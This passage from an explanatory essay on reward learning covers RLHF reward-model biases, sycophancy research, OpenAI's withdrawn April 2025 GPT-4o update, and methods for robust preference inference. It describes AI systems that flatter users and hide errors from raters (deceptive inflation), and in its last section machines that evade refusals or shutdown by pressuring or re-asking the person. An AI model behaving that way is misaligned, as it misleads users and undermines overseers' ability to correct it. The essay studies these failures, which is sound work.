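P(y preferred to y′) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)))).

This is the noisily rational model again, with the gap between two scores in place of θ − p. Lang and colleagues multiply the gap by β. Leaving β out is the same as setting it to 1, which only fixes the unit of the scores.

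Engineers look for the scores that make the raters' choices most probable. If raters prefer one answer to another 73% of the time, the fitted gap between the two scores is ln(0.73/0.27), or about 1. Adding the same number to every answer's score leaves the predictions unchanged, so only the gaps matter. Lang and colleagues cite a result by Joar Skalse and others that unlimited comparisons provide enough information to identify the best behaviour if raters see everything the system did and the model of their choices is correct.

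### What a shared lean does

Suppose a user states something false. One answer corrects it and another agrees with it. By the raters' own considered standards the correction is better by 0.5, but they find agreement pleasant and treat the agreeing answer as if it were better by 1 than it is. They therefore prefer it with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−(−0.5 + 1))) ≈ 0.622,

and the fitted reward puts agreement ahead by 0.5. These are the staples person's numbers at 10.5 staples. As with v + b, more comparisons only give a more precise estimate of the sum of the real gap and the lean.

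Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove a general version in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, where sycophancy means endorsing a user's false belief. For each pair of an agreeing answer and a correcting one, they convert the share of raters who prefer the agreeing answer into log odds, then average the log odds over all pairs. If the Bradley–Terry model can fit the raters' choices, the learned reward is higher on average for agreeing answers exactly when this average is positive.

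The reward can be higher for correction even when raters prefer agreement in most pairings. Suppose there are ten agreeing answers and one correction. Raters prefer nine of the agreeing answers to the correction 60% of the time, but the tenth is so foolish that they prefer it only 1% of the time. The average log odds are (9 × 0.41 − 4.60)/10 ≈ −0.09, so the reward is slightly higher for correction.

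Raters' leanings may also vary over time. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) also assumes that reward models absorb raters' biases, and proposes an audit for biases caused by changes in a rater's state. Such a bias should be easier to detect than a constant one, because the same person's choices would shift between sessions.

### One score instead of a posterior

Standard reward-model training produces a single fitted score for each answer, rather than a posterior like the staples machine's. The score looks the same whether it is based on ten comparisons or a million. The false certainty comes from the next stage of training, which optimises the score as if it were right. Some newer reward models also estimate their own uncertainty.

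In the second step, engineers usually reward high scores while penalising the assistant for drifting too far from the model they started with. In the ideal case, training multiplies the starting probability of each answer by exp(t × r) and rescales, where r is the answer's score and t is how strongly training favours high scores. This has the same form as Bayes' rule, with the starting model as the prior, and raising t is like counting the same evidence several times.

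Suppose the assistant agrees with the user's mistake 20% of the time before this stage, and every agreeing answer has the same score.

| Training push (t) | Agrees after training on the fitted reward (gap +0.5) | Agrees after training on the true reward (gap −0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 29% | 13% |
| 4 | 65% | 3% |
| 10 | 97% | 0.2% |

A bias that raised the share of agreeing answers among the raters' choices from 38% to 62% has become near-uniform agreement. Shapira and colleagues also show that the average score gap between agreeing answers and corrections can be a poor guide to the effect of strong training. Suppose every correction scores 0, while 99% of agreeing answers score −1 and 1% score 5. The average favours correction, and training with t = 0.5 reduces agreement. But at t = 1, the few high-scoring answers outweigh the rest and agreement rises.

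The paper proposes subtracting a penalty from the scores of agreeing answers, just large enough to keep training from increasing sycophancy. In the example above, a penalty of 0.5 holds agreement at 20%. Fully cancelling the raters' bias toward agreement would take a penalty of 1, but engineers would need to know the true reward to choose that figure. They can calculate the smaller penalty from the fitted scores and the starting model.

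### Measured leanings towards agreement and length

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, examined 15,000 comparisons made by human raters, from a dataset that Anthropic had collected. GPT-4 labelled how the two answers in each pair differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and whether they matched the user's beliefs. A statistical model then predicted the raters' choices from these labels. It was right on 71.3% of the comparisons held back for testing, about as accurate as a reward model with 52 billion parameters.

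Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors of which answer people preferred, though truthfulness also raised an answer's chances. A single feature changed the probability that an answer was preferred by at most about 6 percentage points. At β = 1, a bias of about a quarter of a staple would shift an even choice by that much. This bias toward agreement is slight and matters mainly when the answers are otherwise close.

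When Sharma and colleagues optimised answers to score higher on the reward model used for Claude 2, some forms of sycophancy increased and others decreased, perhaps because the scores rewarded several things at once. More capable models aren't necessarily less sycophantic. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) recounts an early finding by Ethan Perez and colleagues that larger language models more often repeated a user's preferred answer.

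More recently, *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five open reward models directly, using questions that each model could answer correctly without help. It then added a user's suggestion and recorded how often the reward model gave the suggested answer the highest score.

| Reward model | Sides with a user who is wrong | Sides with a user who is right |
|---|---|---|
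| DeBERTa (older) | 63% | 60% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58% | 99.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43% | 84% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 31% | 89% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 24% | 96% |

An ideal reward model would score 0% in the first column and 100% in the second. The newer models come closer, but the best of them still favors agreement with the mistaken user about a quarter of the time. None has more than about eight billion parameters, so these rates may not hold for the reward models behind commercial assistants.

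Shapira and colleagues took factual questions in which the user had signalled a false belief, and used public reward models to score 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of the questions. Choosing the highest-scoring of several answers increased agreement on these questions and reduced it on those where the correcting answers had the higher average. A language model wrote the test answers under instructions to agree or correct, so answers that arise naturally may be less clear-cut.

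Designers who try to remove a known bias can introduce the opposite one. Older reward models tend to favour long answers. Fein and colleagues tested reward models on school maths problems with a wrong answer of about 184 words and a right answer in two versions, of about 171 and 477 words. The DeBERTa model did no better than chance when the right answer was short but usually picked it when it was long. Several newer models, whose makers had curated the data to remove the preference for length, sometimes made the opposite error, scoring a short wrong answer above a long right one.

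### Correcting one bias at a time

Fein and colleagues tried to remove such biases after training. They compared a reward model's internal activity on long and short answers, took the average difference as a direction, and removed the activity along that direction before the model computed its score. When they had the model pick from 64 candidate answers to each prompt, the average strength of the correlation between score and length fell from 0.10 to 0.04. Accuracy on a general benchmark fell only slightly, from 70.1% to 69.3%.

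The method also reduced a bias against hedged answers. But Fein and colleagues couldn't use it to reduce sycophancy, meaning agreement with a user's wrong suggestions, without trade-offs such as less agreement with right ones. This would make sense if a user's suggestion is often good evidence about the answer, because counting it would then help the reward model judge answers correctly.

A correction can work on its target and still make the assistant worse. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a small Llama model with increasing penalties on length. Its average answer shrank from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended, but its accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 56% to 41% and its average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84. Training without the penalty had changed neither accuracy nor confidence, so the penalty was responsible. This is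 probably because hedging takes words, so an assistant penalized for length drops its caveats.

The same difficulty arose when the staples person had two offsetting biases and the machine corrected only one. Lamparth and colleagues prove that a fixed set of test answers can't reveal it. Even if the true reward is known for every test answer, a successful correction can produce the same scores as one that shifts the bias elsewhere. Engineers have to train or select with the corrected reward and then check several features of the resulting answers. None of the 30 published corrections surveyed in the paper came with enough reported evidence to establish that it succeeded.

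### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, which was then a main ChatGPT model. It began withdrawing the update three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and that user ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI called this explanation an early assessment and published no experiment that isolated the effect of the ratings.

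With thumbs ratings, the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answer. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that this produces more sycophancy than using separate raters would, because people favour answers that match their own beliefs, including mistaken beliefs. The GPT-4o episode is consistent with that conjecture but doesn't test it.

OpenAI's decision to launch the update also resembles the staples machine's treatment of refusals. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they hadn't identified sycophancy. OpenAI went ahead because the standard evaluations looked good and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. It later called this the wrong decision. The users' approval outweighed the testers' objections even though the approval carried the bias. Here people weighed the evidence, so they could reverse the decision, and they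 did within days.

### Raters who see only part of the work

Unbiased raters can also teach a false value if they don't see everything the assistant did. Standard RLHF assumes they see all of it. In an example from Lang and colleagues, an assistant installing software can send error messages where the user will never see them.

Suppose a failed installation is worth −5 to the rater and an untouched computer is worth 0. When the log shows an error, she knows the installation failed. When it shows nothing, she thinks there is a 90% chance the assistant left the computer alone, so she values what she sees at −0.5. The model then predicts that she will prefer a hidden failure to a visible one 99% of the time. The fitted reward is 4.5 higher for the hidden failure, although the two outcomes are equally bad.

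With unlimited comparisons, RLHF in this setting favours whatever looks best to the rater. Lang and colleagues prove that if what she sees depends only on what happened, an assistant that is optimal by appearances but not by her real standard must make things look better than they are (deceptive inflation), sacrifice real value to make good work more visible (overjustification), or do both.

In AXRP's *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons*, Emmons, who co-wrote the paper, illustrates deceptive inflation and overjustification with a child whose parents have told him to clean the house. He can sweep the dirt under the furniture, or he can keep carrying the broom past his parents while they watch television. Emmons adds that a system can meet the definition of deceptive inflation without understanding anyone's beliefs, since it can learn to hide errors by trial and error if doing so earns better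 ratings. Filan suggested that someone worried about what an AI is doing may partly welcome overjustification, since it keeps people informed.

If designers know what the rater could see and how she understood it, they can sometimes recover her real values. Lang and colleagues find that in other cases her values remain ambiguous whatever she chooses, and acting on the wrong interpretation can have extremely bad results.

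### Raters who want different things

The discussion so far has assumed that raters share one set of values, but companies combine choices from many people. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first account of the withdrawn update, noted that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week and that a single default can't suit them all.

Suppose 70% of raters slightly prefer an answer without a safety warning, by 1 unit, while 30% badly need the warning and prefer it by 4. If none of them is biased, the share of choices in favour of the warning is

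0.7 × 0.269 + 0.3 × 0.982 ≈ 0.483.

The fitted reward scores the answer with the warning 0.07 lower than the answer without it, which matches nobody's values. It also has the opposite sign to the average preference, which favours the warning by 0.7 × (−1) + 0.3 × 4 = 0.5. The strong preferences count for too little because a person's probability of choosing an answer can't exceed one, however much she needs it. Taking the average assumes that we can compare the strength of different people's preferences, which is disputed.

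More raters from the same population would only make the 48.3% estimate more precise. Siththaranjan and colleagues analysed this kind of problem in 2023. In Lang and colleagues' summary, the learning algorithm lacks relevant information, such as who each rater is. A system that knew which group a user belonged to could give each group what it wanted. In *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, Gans (2026) uses economics to reach the related conclusion that training on one fixed weighting of goals gives up flexibility when people's goals are uncertain or varied.

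### Means learned as ends

A standard reward model can learn the wrong values even from a single unbiased person who sees everything, because people often choose things for what they lead to. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, describe Alice, who picks vegetables over ice cream. An assistant should cook vegetables more often if she likes the taste, but look for healthier ice cream if she dislikes vegetables and picks them to be healthy.

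The paper proves that the usual method can miss this distinction completely. Suppose a person compares single steps from the same starting point and takes into account what each step will lead to. With unlimited data, the fitted reward for a step equals its full future value, apart from a constant, so a step that is useful only as a means is scored as if it were valuable in itself.

An everyday version of the paper's main example shows how severe the consequences can be. A patient loses 1 from a day in the waiting room, gains 20 from the day of treatment that follows, and gains nothing from a day at home. Each day at home brings a one-in-fifteen chance of a new appointment. If she goes whenever she can, she gains an average of 19 every 17 days, or about 1.1 a day. She therefore usually chooses the waiting room over home, and the fitted reward for the waiting room is about 16.8 higher. A machine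 that maximises this reward keeps her in the waiting room for ever, where she loses 1 a day.

With these numbers, a much smaller confusion has the same result, in which the reward is 87% her real reward and 13% future value. The problem arises when the end is hard to reach often, while the means is unpleasant but easy to repeat. Marklund and colleagues expect it in more complex settings too, but say that real learned rewards are unlikely to be an exact mixture of this kind.

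Something similar may happen with confident wording. A rater might prefer confident answers because they tend to be right, and the reward model might then reward confidence itself. All five models that Fein and colleagues tested favoured a wrong answer stated directly over the same answer with a hedge, though the experiment doesn't show where that preference came from.

### Less reliance on raw choices

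Developers can also train assistants with rewards that don't come from human comparisons, which weakens the parallel with the staples machine. In programming and mathematics, they can reward an assistant when its code passes tests or a proof checker accepts its argument, so there is no rater whose bias could affect the reward. A badly designed test can still reward the wrong thing, but engineers can inspect and repair a test more easily than a habit shared by thousands of raters. There is no comparable check for advice, feedback and conversation, where the GPT-4o update went wrong.

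Another approach is to have an AI system judge answers by written principles. Shapira and colleagues take their results as support for this approach, since the sycophancy they describe comes from human preferences. But replacing the human raters doesn't guarantee that the sycophancy disappears. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) fitted a reward to the preferences of Google's Gemma model, guided by Anthropic's constitution for Claude. The constitution discourages sycophancy, yet the fitted reward still gave it a positive weight. The paper then forbade positive weights on undesirable behaviour, and the assistant's feedback became less sensitive to users' stated opinions. The designers had supplied the missing information by stating which features should count against an answer.

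In the GPT-4o case, expert testers noticed something that didn't show up in the ratings, but OpenAI overruled them. This is some evidence for giving experts more weight, though it comes from a single launch.

A plain statement can also change what a reward model favours. Sharma and colleagues made a less sycophantic version of the Claude 2 reward model by adding a dialogue in which the user explicitly asks for truthful answers. The answers selected with this version were more truthful than those selected with the original. Both versions were trained on the same comparisons, so the improvement came from the request. The staples person could help her machine in the same way by telling it that she finds it awkward to say no, which it could never learn from her answers to its offers.

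## Ways to keep a machine from settling on a wrong value

A person can tell a machine about her bias only if she knows she has it, so designers also need methods that don't depend on her reporting it. They can change how much the machine learns from her answers, which offers it makes, or how far it acts on its conclusions. No single change fully protects the person in the staples example, but some of them make up for each other's weaknesses.

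### Checking whether any hypothesis fits

Bayes' rule can make a machine certain of a hypothesis that predicts badly. One remedy is for the machine to check how well its best hypothesis explains what the person did, and to learn less from that behavior when the hypothesis explains little of it.

*Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) describes this check in a robot arm that carries a cup and learns from people's pushes. Suppose someone pushes the arm away because it is too close to her body, but the robot's model doesn't include distance from people. The push also lowers the arm slightly, so an ordinary learner infers that she wants the cup nearer the table. The new method calculates the gentlest push that would have lowered the arm by the same amount. If she pushed much harder than that, she probably wanted something else.

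The robot converts this comparison into an estimate of β:

β = k / (2 × (her effort − least effort needed)),

where effort is the squared size of the push and k is the number of joints it can act on. With seven joints, an effort of 10 gives a β of 3.5 if 9 would have been enough, and 0.5 if 3 would have been enough. A low β tells the robot that the push probably concerned something outside its model, so it learns little from it. To know what counts as low, the robot needs examples of pushes with a known purpose, which the researchers collected from 12 people.

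Another 12 people corrected the robot as it moved a cup. When they corrected something the model left out, the robot with the check came closer to what they wanted than an ordinary learner did. When the model included what they were correcting, the two did equally well. The check limits the damage from an incomplete model, but it doesn't identify what is missing.

In the staples example, the check would catch the mistake of the designer who expected too many wrongful refusals, because neither of her hypotheses came close to predicting the person's answers. It might also catch the error of the machine that can't see colour, when the person values blue paperclips at 12 staples and grey ones at 8. If that machine offers each colour at both prices, the person accepts 61% of offers at 9 staples and 39% at 11, and the machine infers a rate of 10 and a β of about 0.45. If the person's β is 1 in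 other trades, the drop suggests that the machine's model is missing something, though tiredness would cause a similar drop.

The biased person passes the check, because θ = 11 predicts her answers perfectly at every price. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) acknowledge in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* that a robot can often explain a person fairly well with the wrong hypotheses, especially if it has many to choose from. They expect the robot to need much more input before it can rule out every wrong hypothesis, and they call for research on how to ask for varied input.

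A machine can also use outside information to decide which answers to give less weight. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* uses a language model to estimate how likely each human comparison is to be biased, and sets β separately for each one. The paper reports better reward learning even when the language model makes mistakes. Suppose a salesperson is present for half the offers and makes the staples person more likely to accept. At 10.5 staples she accepts half of all offers, so the machine estimates her rate at 10.5. If a language model identifies 80% of the offers made with the salesperson present and the machine ignores them, the estimate falls to about 10.17.

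However, the judge has to be selective. If the person always leans towards accepting and the machine lowers β to 0.25 for all her answers, its estimate from offers at 10.5 staples rises from 11 to 12.5.

### Offering the reverse trade

So far, the machine has only offered the person paperclips for her staples. Suppose it also offers her staples for her paperclips. If she treats every offer as one staple better than it is, she will buy a paperclip half the time at 11 staples and sell a paperclip half the time at 9. An unbiased person would do both at 10, so the machine can detect the bias from the gap between the two prices.

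| Her bias | Price at which she buys half the time | Price at which she sells half the time | Average of the two | Half the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Leans towards yes by 1 | 11 | 9 | 10 | 1 |
| Reluctant by 1 to part with what she has | 9 | 11 | 10 | −1 |
| Overrates paperclips by 1 | 11 | 11 | 11 | 0 |
| Leans towards yes by 1 when buying and 0.4 when selling | 11 | 9.6 | 10.3 | 0.7 |

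In the second and third rows, the average is her true rate and half the gap is her lean towards yes. With a hundred offers in each direction, all near these prices, the machine can estimate both numbers with a standard error of about 0.14 staples, which is small enough to detect a bias of one staple easily.

Reverse trades help even a machine that has no term for bias. If it makes fifty offers of each kind at 10.5 staples, the person accepts about 62% of the chances to buy and 82% of the chances to sell. The odds are then about 17,000 to 1 in favour of θ = 10, the true value. A machine that considers every rate settles on 10.1. It would predict that she accepts only 40% of the chances to buy and 60% of the chances to sell, so a check of fit would now show that something is wrong.

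The test fails if she overrates paperclips themselves, perhaps because she thinks she uses more of them than she does. She will then pay too much for them and also demand too much when selling them, so both prices are 11. Trading paperclips for erasers wouldn't expose the error, because she would overrate the paperclips there too. The machine would need evidence about how useful the paperclips turn out to be.

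The last row shows another weakness of the calculation. It assumes that her lean is equally strong in both directions, which her choices can't confirm. Still, an estimate of 10.3 is better than 11, and it is low enough for the machine to refuse to buy at 10.5.

Designers of chat assistants could apply the same idea to sycophancy. Raters could compare two answers, X and Y, once after the user says X is right and once after the user says Y is right. Suppose X is really better by 0.5 and raters favour the answer that agrees with the user by 1. The fitted score for X will be 1.5 higher than for Y in the first case and 0.5 lower in the second. The average is the real gap, 0.5, and the designers can find it without knowing which answer is correct. But this wouldn't expose a liking for long answers, since the longer answer stays longer whatever the user says.

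### Counting each answer for less

A designer who suspects that the choice model is wrong can make the machine learn more slowly. The simplest way is to raise the likelihood to a power below one before applying Bayes' rule. With a power of 0.1, ten answers count as much as one would otherwise. After a hundred offers to the biased person, the odds for the false value are e^1.2, or about 3.3 to 1, instead of e^12. But after a thousand offers they reach e^12, so a fixed power only delays the false certainty.

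Miller and Dunson (2015), in *Robust Bayesian inference via coarsening*, make the power shrink as the data grow. They assume that the observed answers are a distorted copy of ideal answers that would fit the model. For each hypothesis, they calculate the probability that the ideal answers would fall close to the observed ones, measuring closeness by KL divergence. Since nobody knows exactly how large the distortion is, they give it an exponential distribution with a mean of 1/α. The result is approximately Bayes' rule with the likelihood raised to the power

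1 / (1 + n/α),

where n is the number of answers. All n answers together then count as n / (1 + n/α) ordinary ones, which is always less than α.

They illustrate this with an experiment that should produce heads half the time, but errors raise the share to 51%. An ordinary Bayesian eventually becomes certain that the true share isn't one half. If the designer allows for errors of about two percentage points, α is 1 / (2 × 0.02²) = 1,250, and the coarsened posterior still favours one half. With a larger departure from the model, such as 56% heads, the coarsened posterior also rejects one half, given enough data.

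The table applies both methods to the biased person, with every offer at 10.5 staples.

| Offers | Ordinary odds for θ = 11 | Fixed power of 0.1 | Coarsened, α = 50 | Coarsened, α = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 163,000 to 1 | 3.3 to 1 | 55 to 1 | 2.4 to 1 |
| 1,000 | over 10^52 to 1 | 163,000 to 1 | 303 to 1 | 2.6 to 1 |
| 10,000 | over 10^521 to 1 | over 10^52 to 1 | 391 to 1 | 2.6 to 1 |

The designer still has to choose α. The bias produces a divergence of 0.122 nats, so a designer who expected distortions of that size would set α to about 8. The machine would then never become very sure of the false value, but it would also never become very sure of the true value when the person is unbiased. Miller and Dunson call this the main disadvantage of their method. The posterior can be too spread out if the model is more accurate than expected.

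Coarsening also does not change the machine's best guess. If the machine considers every rate and α is 8, its 95% range runs from about 9.6 to 12.4 staples. The range includes the true rate, but its centre is still 11, so a machine that acts on its average estimate will still buy at 10.5.

The extra doubt doesn't necessarily make the machine ask, either. In the comparison between θ = 10 and θ = 11, odds of 2.6 to 1 make it 72% sure of the false value. It then expects to gain her 0.22 staples' worth by buying without asking and 0.17 by asking, so it buys. It would keep asking only if α were about 4 or less, which would give everything she has ever done the weight of about four answers.

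*Robustifying likelihoods by optimistically re-weighting data* (2023) adapts coarsening for people who want one best estimate instead of a posterior. This version might suit standard reward models better because they also produce a single score, but a single score can't show the doubt that coarsening preserves. Miller and Dunson say that designers should model the distortion instead if they can do so easily. Designers can model a person's lean towards saying yes by using reverse trades.

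### Asking for what the behaviour leaves out

Sometimes a machine can work out which of a person's values their behaviour doesn't reveal, and ask about them. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) gives the example of a woman teaching a robot to carry coffee. She concentrates on keeping the cup upright, and the cup passes a laptop at varying distances. The robot can't tell whether she doesn't care about the laptop or was too busy to attend to it.

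The robot measures how much each feature varies across a person's demonstrations and compares this with the variation across simulated demonstrators, some of whom care about the feature and some of whom don't. If the distance to the laptop varies a lot, the robot says it is uncertain how to handle it and requests more demonstrations. When it combines the original and new demonstrations, it gives each feature a separate β in each set. Distance to the laptop gets a low β in the original set and a high one in the new set.

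Merker and colleagues asked twelve people to give demonstrations to a real robot arm. Some requests included an explanation of what the robot was unsure about, some came after the robot had shown what it would do, and others included no guidance. They measured the change in the quality of the learned reward as a percentage of the range of possible scores. Quality rose by 2.1% with explanations, but fell by 1.6% when the robot first showed what it would do and by 1.8% without guidance.

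The improvement depended on the separate values of β. When Merker and colleagues weighted all demonstrations equally, the reward got worse by 1.7% even with explanations. When they used the separate values in all three conditions, the differences between conditions were no longer statistically significant. But the robot has a good reason to use separate values only after an explanation, because without one it has no information about what people were attending to. Explanations didn't reduce people's workload, and only five of the twelve preferred them. The explanations in this study always named the right feature, and a robot in use might not always do so.

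This method wouldn't detect the staples person's bias, because the bias doesn't make her choices more variable. The machine could still tell her its conclusion and ask whether a paperclip is really worth 11 staples to her. But someone who finds it awkward to say no may agree with that too, so it would be safer to ask how many staples a paperclip is worth to her.

Suppose she answers 10, and the machine assumes that this answer is 99 times more likely from someone with a rate of 10 than from someone with a rate of 11. The odds for the false value, 11, fall from 163,000 to 1 to about 1,600 to 1, so an ordinary Bayesian machine would dismiss her answer as another mistake. If coarsening had kept the odds for 11 from her choices at 2.6 to 1, the same answer would make the odds about 38 to 1 in favour of the true value, 10. Slower learning from choices is more useful when the machine can also get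 a different kind of evidence.

### People who are still learning what they like

Another approach is to assume something weaker than noisy rationality. Biechy and colleagues note that research on imperfect demonstrators often assumes that their errors disappear with more data. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* works out what a machine can infer under two versions of this assumption.

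In the weaker version, a person's average loss shrinks to zero, and the machine can learn only which action she prefers. The proof uses the example of someone who always chooses the same action. She may value only that action, or she may value all actions equally, and the machine can't tell which, however long it watches her. Similarly, a person who always accepts paperclips at nine staples might value them at 10 staples or at 100.

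In the stronger version, the person chooses in a noisily rational way based on her current estimate of her own values, and that estimate approaches the truth. A machine that knows β can then recover how much she values each option by averaging over her choices. If the error in her estimate shrinks in proportion to 1/√t, where t is the number of choices she has made, the machine's average error shrinks nearly as fast. The guarantee is weaker when she rarely chooses some of the options, because the machine then has little evidence about them.

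Suppose the staples person at first thinks a paperclip is worth 11 staples, when its true value to her is 10, and her error falls as 1/√t. Her error averages about 0.19 staples over a hundred offers, so the machine's estimate is about 10.2. After ten thousand offers, the estimate is about 10.02. A machine that gave more weight to her recent choices would get close to 10 sooner. Neither machine would correct for a lasting bias.

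### Keeping every value that might be right

Designers may find it easier to say how badly a person chooses than what kinds of mistakes she makes. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) replace the model of how people choose with a stated limit on how far each demonstrator falls short of the best behaviour. The machine keeps every reward function under which all the demonstrators stay within their limits. It doesn't assign these functions probabilities, so seeing the same behaviour again can't make it more confident, and only a new kind of behaviour can rule out more of them.

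Kim and colleagues prove that this approach can identify the right reward functions even if every demonstrator performs poorly, provided that together they cover enough of the task. In one test, each demonstrator crossed a grid knowing about only one of its 20 portals. The researchers measured how far the truly best behaviour fell short of optimal under the learned reward, so zero was perfect. As the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20, this shortfall fell from 0.389 to 0.043. With a standard method based on noisy rationality, it hardly changed, going from 0.564 to 0.550.

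They also trained a small language model on arithmetic problems, with five demonstrators who could each use only one of five tools. The learned model preferred a perfect solution to a slightly flawed one 70% of the time on average, compared with 32% for the standard method. A model that scored all solutions equally would have got 50%.

The guarantees hold only if the declared limits are right. At 10.5 staples, the biased person loses an average of 0.31 staples' worth per offer. If the designer declares a limit of 0.35, the machine keeps every rate between 9.94 and 11.43, including the true one. But she loses more at higher prices. At 11.5 staples her average loss is 0.57, so the same limit is too strict and rules out every rate below 10.57. All the remaining rates, from 10.57 to 11.43, make the trade at 10.5 look good, so the machine reaches the same false conclusion as the original machine,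 even though it doesn't use probabilities.

Kim and colleagues acknowledge that designers may not know the limits, and suggest starting with loose ones and tightening them gradually while checking performance. This would be difficult in the staples example, because a designer who doesn't know the person's true rate can't easily check whether the machine is performing well.

When Kim and colleagues need a single reward function, they pick the one that gives the demonstrators the greatest advantage over some much worse behaviour, such as random choice. The staples person accepts 62% of offers at 10.5, while random choice accepts half, so her advantage is 0.12 × (θ − 10.5), which is greatest when θ is the highest rate still allowed. With the limit of 0.35 and offers only at 10.5, the machine would choose 11.43, which is further from the truth than 11. The machine would do better to keep the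 whole range of allowed rates and account for it when it acts.

### Acting on a range of values

Suppose the machine has narrowed v to between 10 and 12 staples. A very cautious machine would make only trades that are good at every rate in this range. It would buy paperclips for less than 10 staples and sell them for more than 12, so it would never leave the person worse off than doing nothing. But if v were 12, it would miss purchases worth up to two staples each to her. Treating v as 11 would halve the largest possible loss but might leave her worse off than doing nothing.

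The machine could instead compare its decisions with hers. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* mentions a method by Umar Syed and Robert Schapire that can produce behaviour better than the human's. It looks for the behaviour whose advantage over the person's own is greatest in the worst case. For the staples person, this gives a simple rule:

- Below 10 staples, buying is good at every rate in the range, so the machine buys without asking and prevents her wrongful refusals.
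- Above 12 staples, buying is bad at every rate in the range, so it doesn't buy.
- Between 10 and 12 staples, any departure from her own pattern of answers would leave her worse off at some rate in the range. The machine therefore lets her decide.

This machine asks exactly when the answer depends on something it doesn't know. The machine that relied on its average estimate of 10.7 was similarly uncertain but bought at 10.5 without asking. However, the rule depends on an accurate range. A machine left with rates between 10.57 and 11.43 would also buy at 10.5 without asking.

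A machine that considers several features can also avoid the ones it doesn't understand. Bobu and colleagues describe an earlier robot that used the features it was confident about to plan its movements and avoided the others. The robot still assumed that its model contained everything the person wanted, so it couldn't avoid a feature it had never represented.

Engineers can also estimate uncertainty in the reward models for chat assistants, for example by training several models and comparing their scores for the same answer. When the scores disagree, engineers can subtract a penalty, so that the assistant gets less reward for strange answers on which the scores are little more than guesses.

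Subtracting a penalty for uncertainty doesn't correct a bias that all the raters share. Suppose raters prefer an agreeing answer to a correction 62% of the time, although the correction is better. After a hundred comparisons, the fitted reward gap is about 0.49, with a standard error of about 0.21. Subtracting two standard errors still leaves the agreeing answer ahead by 0.08. After ten thousand comparisons, the penalty has almost disappeared and the agreeing answer is ahead by 0.45. Reward models trained on these comparisons give similar scores because they have learned from the same biased choices.

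### Obeying refusals by rule

A designer can also require the machine to accept a refusal, whatever it believes about the person's values. The machine still proposes only trades it thinks are good, but it carries them out only if she agrees. The next table shows the average loss per offer, compared with perfect choices, when prices are spread evenly between 5 and 15 staples. In both columns the machine is certain that her rate is 11.

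| Who decides | Biased person with a rate of 10 | Unbiased person with a rate of 11 |
|---|---|---|
| She answers every offer | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| The machine decides alone | 0.05 | 0 |
| The machine proposes and she can refuse | 0.06 | 0.08 |

For the biased person, the rule does only about 0.01 staples per offer worse than letting the machine decide alone. It stops some of the bad trades between 10 and 11 staples, which nearly makes up for the good trades she refuses by mistake. If the machine is right about her, the loss is 0.08 staples per offer.

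In return, the rule protects her from errors much larger than one staple. Suppose one offer in a thousand involves a harm that the machine's model leaves out, and she would nearly always notice it and refuse. The rule is then worth having if the harm averages more than about 12 staples for the biased person, or about 80 for the unbiased one. A designer can make this calculation knowing only roughly how common and how serious the harm is, without knowing what it might be.

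The rule works badly if the person can't judge the proposals. If the unbiased person in the table answered at random, she would block half of all good trades and end up with about 0.9 fewer staples per offer. The toddler in the self-driving car has the same problem, which is a good reason to let someone who understands the machine's proposals decide whether to refuse them.

A machine that has to obey refusals may also try to avoid receiving them, as Carey's faulty robot did when it went round the place where the shutdown command worked. The staples machine could do something similar by making it more awkward to say no. If it raised the person's bias from one staple to three, she would accept 92% of offers at 10.5 instead of 62%. A machine certain that her rate was 11 would count this as a gain of 0.15 staples per offer, when she would actually lose 0.15.

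The machine could also ask again. If it repeats an offer at 10.5 staples after each refusal, the biased person has a 95% chance of accepting by the third attempt. The rule therefore has to specify how the machine may ask and how long a refusal lasts.
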